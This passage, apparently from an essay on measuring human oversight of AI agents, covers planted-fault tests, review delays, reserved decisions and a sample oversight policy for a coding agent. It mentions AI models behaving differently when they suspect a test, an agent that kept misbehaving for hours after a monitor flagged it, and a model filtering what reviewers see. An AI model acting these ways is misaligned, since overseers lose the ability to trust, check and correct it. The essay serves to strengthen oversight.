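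The airport tests also show that a good measure can be wasted if its results aren't collected or studied. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that some airports failed to report results from the projected images between 2009 and 2014. GAO blamed incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploads, and found that the gaps limited TSA's ability to use the results to improve training. GAO testified the same year that TSA had found the pass rates unreliable for one of its covert tests, in which role players tried to get past screeners. TSA officials also said that they didn't systematically look for national trends in test results. A company that plants faults therefore has to decide who will collect the results and what will happen when they are bad.

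Suppose the company plants 50 faults and its engineers catch 35, or 70%. Fifty is a small sample, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. Wilson's method, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is 0.7, n is 50 and z is 1.96. This works out at 0.686 ± 0.123, or about 56% to 81%. The range is wide, but it is enough to reject a claim that the engineers catch nine in ten. If they had caught 140 of 200, also 70%, the range would be about 63% to 76%.

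The calculation assumes that the faults are equally hard to spot and that the verdicts are independent, and neither assumption will be quite true. It also covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

Reviewers also behave differently when they suspect a test, as AI models do. Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate how many problems people catch in ordinary work. Planting too many faults could make this worse. A company with ten releases a day has about 650 a quarter, and if one in 50 is faulty, 13 of them are. Adding 50 planted faults would raise the share of faulty releases from 2% to 9%, and the engineers would soon learn to expect them. Among 5,200 requests, the same 50 faults would raise the share only from 2% to about 3%. A small company should therefore spread its planted faults over a year or more, even though it will wait longer for a result.

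Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove any that the engineers approve, before customers receive them.

### Delays, reserved decisions and bad proposals

Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to measure the time from an agent's action to its correction. They divide it into the delay before a monitor raises an alert, the delay before a person looks at it, and the delay before somebody fixes the problem. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A company that had promised to review every alert within five minutes would have kept its promise, even though the agent ran for almost three hours after it began misbehaving.

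Delays can grow quickly when many alerts arrive at once. At 50 reviews a week, roughly the rate Anthropic reports, 5,000 alerts from a single incident would take 100 weeks to review. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that a company could speed up in an emergency, but it is unclear by how much.

Some decisions may be too important to leave to an agent, however reliable it is. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to list the decisions they reserve for people, such as starting a large training run or weakening agent oversight, and to report every time an agent makes one of these decisions. The coding agent's company could reserve decisions to give an agent new permissions, switch off its logs or relax the approval rules.

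When a decision is reserved for a person, that person must be willing to reject some proposals. Companies can test this by having agents submit deliberately bad proposals and measuring how often reviewers reject them. For example, an agent might propose deleting every account inactive for 30 days to reduce complaints about sign-up. This tests the reviewer's judgment about whether something is worth doing, while a fault planted in code mostly tests whether the engineer reads it.

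### The coding agent's policy, rewritten

The company can use these pieces to replace "a human in the loop" with a rule an outsider could check. The numbers below are invented, and another company might reasonably choose different ones.

| Item | Requirement | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees | One of five named release engineers, with no stake in the task and no more than four hours of reviewing that day | An approval by anyone else, or in a fifth hour |
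| Which actions | Every release, account deletion and change to login settings | Any of these in the logs without an earlier approval of that exact version |
| Information | The changed lines, test results and skipped tests, all shown before the agent's summary | A review screen that shows the summary first or leaves something out |
| Power | Refuse, amend, stop the agent or withdraw a release, with no extra paperwork for refusing | A monthly drill in which the engineer can't stop an agent within a minute |
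| Speed | The agent waits. No answer within four working hours counts as a refusal. Engineers withdraw a bad release within an hour of the first alert | Times in the logs |
| Reliability | Engineers catch at least 45 of 50 faults planted each quarter, and reject at least nine of ten bad proposals a year | Test results, or their absence |
| Reserved decisions | Only the head of engineering may add permissions, switch off logs or relax this policy | Any such change without a signed record |
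| Expiry | The agent's permission to request releases ends after six months unless the head of engineering renews it | A release request after that date |

Under the last row, the agent's permission expires but the duty to oversee it continues. If the whole policy expired, a company that forgot to renew it would still have an agent but no rules for it. Zeltser likewise gives each row of his matrix an expiry date, along with the events that would reopen the decision sooner.

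For the coding agent, those events should include a new model, tool or data source, a change to its instructions, a new kind of task, and a rise of more than 25% in daily requests. The company should also reassess the policy if engineers fail a test, if a model starts filtering what they see, or if a serious fault reaches customers. Several of these events can cause an oversight claim to become inaccurate even though its wording hasn't changed. The agent's supplier can make some changes, such as introducing a new model, without warning, so the company needs to check for them automatically.

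If the engineers catch only 35 of 50 planted faults, the company could require two approvals. Two engineers who each catch 70% would together catch 91% if their mistakes were independent. But they would be reading the same test results and would probably miss many of the same faults, so the company should test the pair before relying on the 91% figure.

### What a level still adds

Under this policy, releases are at level 5 on the ten-level scale and the agent is at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. Either label can summarize the policy for a new employee, as long as everyone knows which scale it belongs to. When the company revises the rules, it can also use the label to find every agent that works this way.

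Levels can also trigger stricter requirements. Suppose the company wants releases to go ahead unless an engineer objects within ten minutes. That would move them from level 5 to level 6, where a bad release goes ahead if the reviewer is too slow, instead of waiting for approval. The policy could require a new test under the ten-minute limit before anyone makes the change. Zheng and colleagues expect most real-world uses of AI agents to stay at A1 to A3, and want much stronger justification and safeguards at A4 and A5, where nobody supervises the individual steps.

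The level shouldn't be the only trigger, because an agent that gains access to customers' payment details may stay at the same level.

### Cost, gaming and false precision

This policy takes a lot of staff time. Five engineers who each review for four hours a day spend about 1,300 hours a quarter on it. If each planted fault takes two hours to write and track, 50 of them add 100 hours, or about 8%. Most of the time therefore goes to reviewing, which the old policy also required without specifying how many hours. For some agents, the policy won't be worth the time. The company could then remove the agent's permission to release software and have a developer do it, or apply the full policy only to the few actions that could do serious damage. A firm with three developers may have no independent reviewer, in which case it should limit what its agents can do.

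People can also game the measures. An engineer who refuses every release will catch every planted fault, so the company also has to count how many sound releases they refuse. Managers who want a good result can plant easy faults or warn the engineers that a test is coming, which is a reason to have someone outside the team choose the faults and schedule the tests. A company can shorten its response times by letting AI agents deal with alerts, so Pistillo and colleagues want it to report those cases separately. Faults that customers report are a useful check on these measures. If engineers catch more planted faults every quarter but customers find as many real ones per release as before, the planted faults have probably become easier to recognise.

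The third objection is that a pass mark of 45 out of 50 looks more precise than it is. Engineers whose true catch rate is exactly 90% would fail about 38% of the time by chance, so the first response to a narrow failure should be another test, not a reprimand. The test is good at exposing weak reviewing, since engineers whose true catch rate is 80% would pass only about 5% of the time.

The 90% standard is also a judgment, but the company can calculate its effect on customers. If one request in 50 is bad, 80 requests a day include 1.6 bad ones on average. Engineers who catch 90% of them let one through about every six working days, and those who catch 70% let one through about every two. Managers can discuss which of these rates their customers would accept, and raise the pass mark if they would accept neither.
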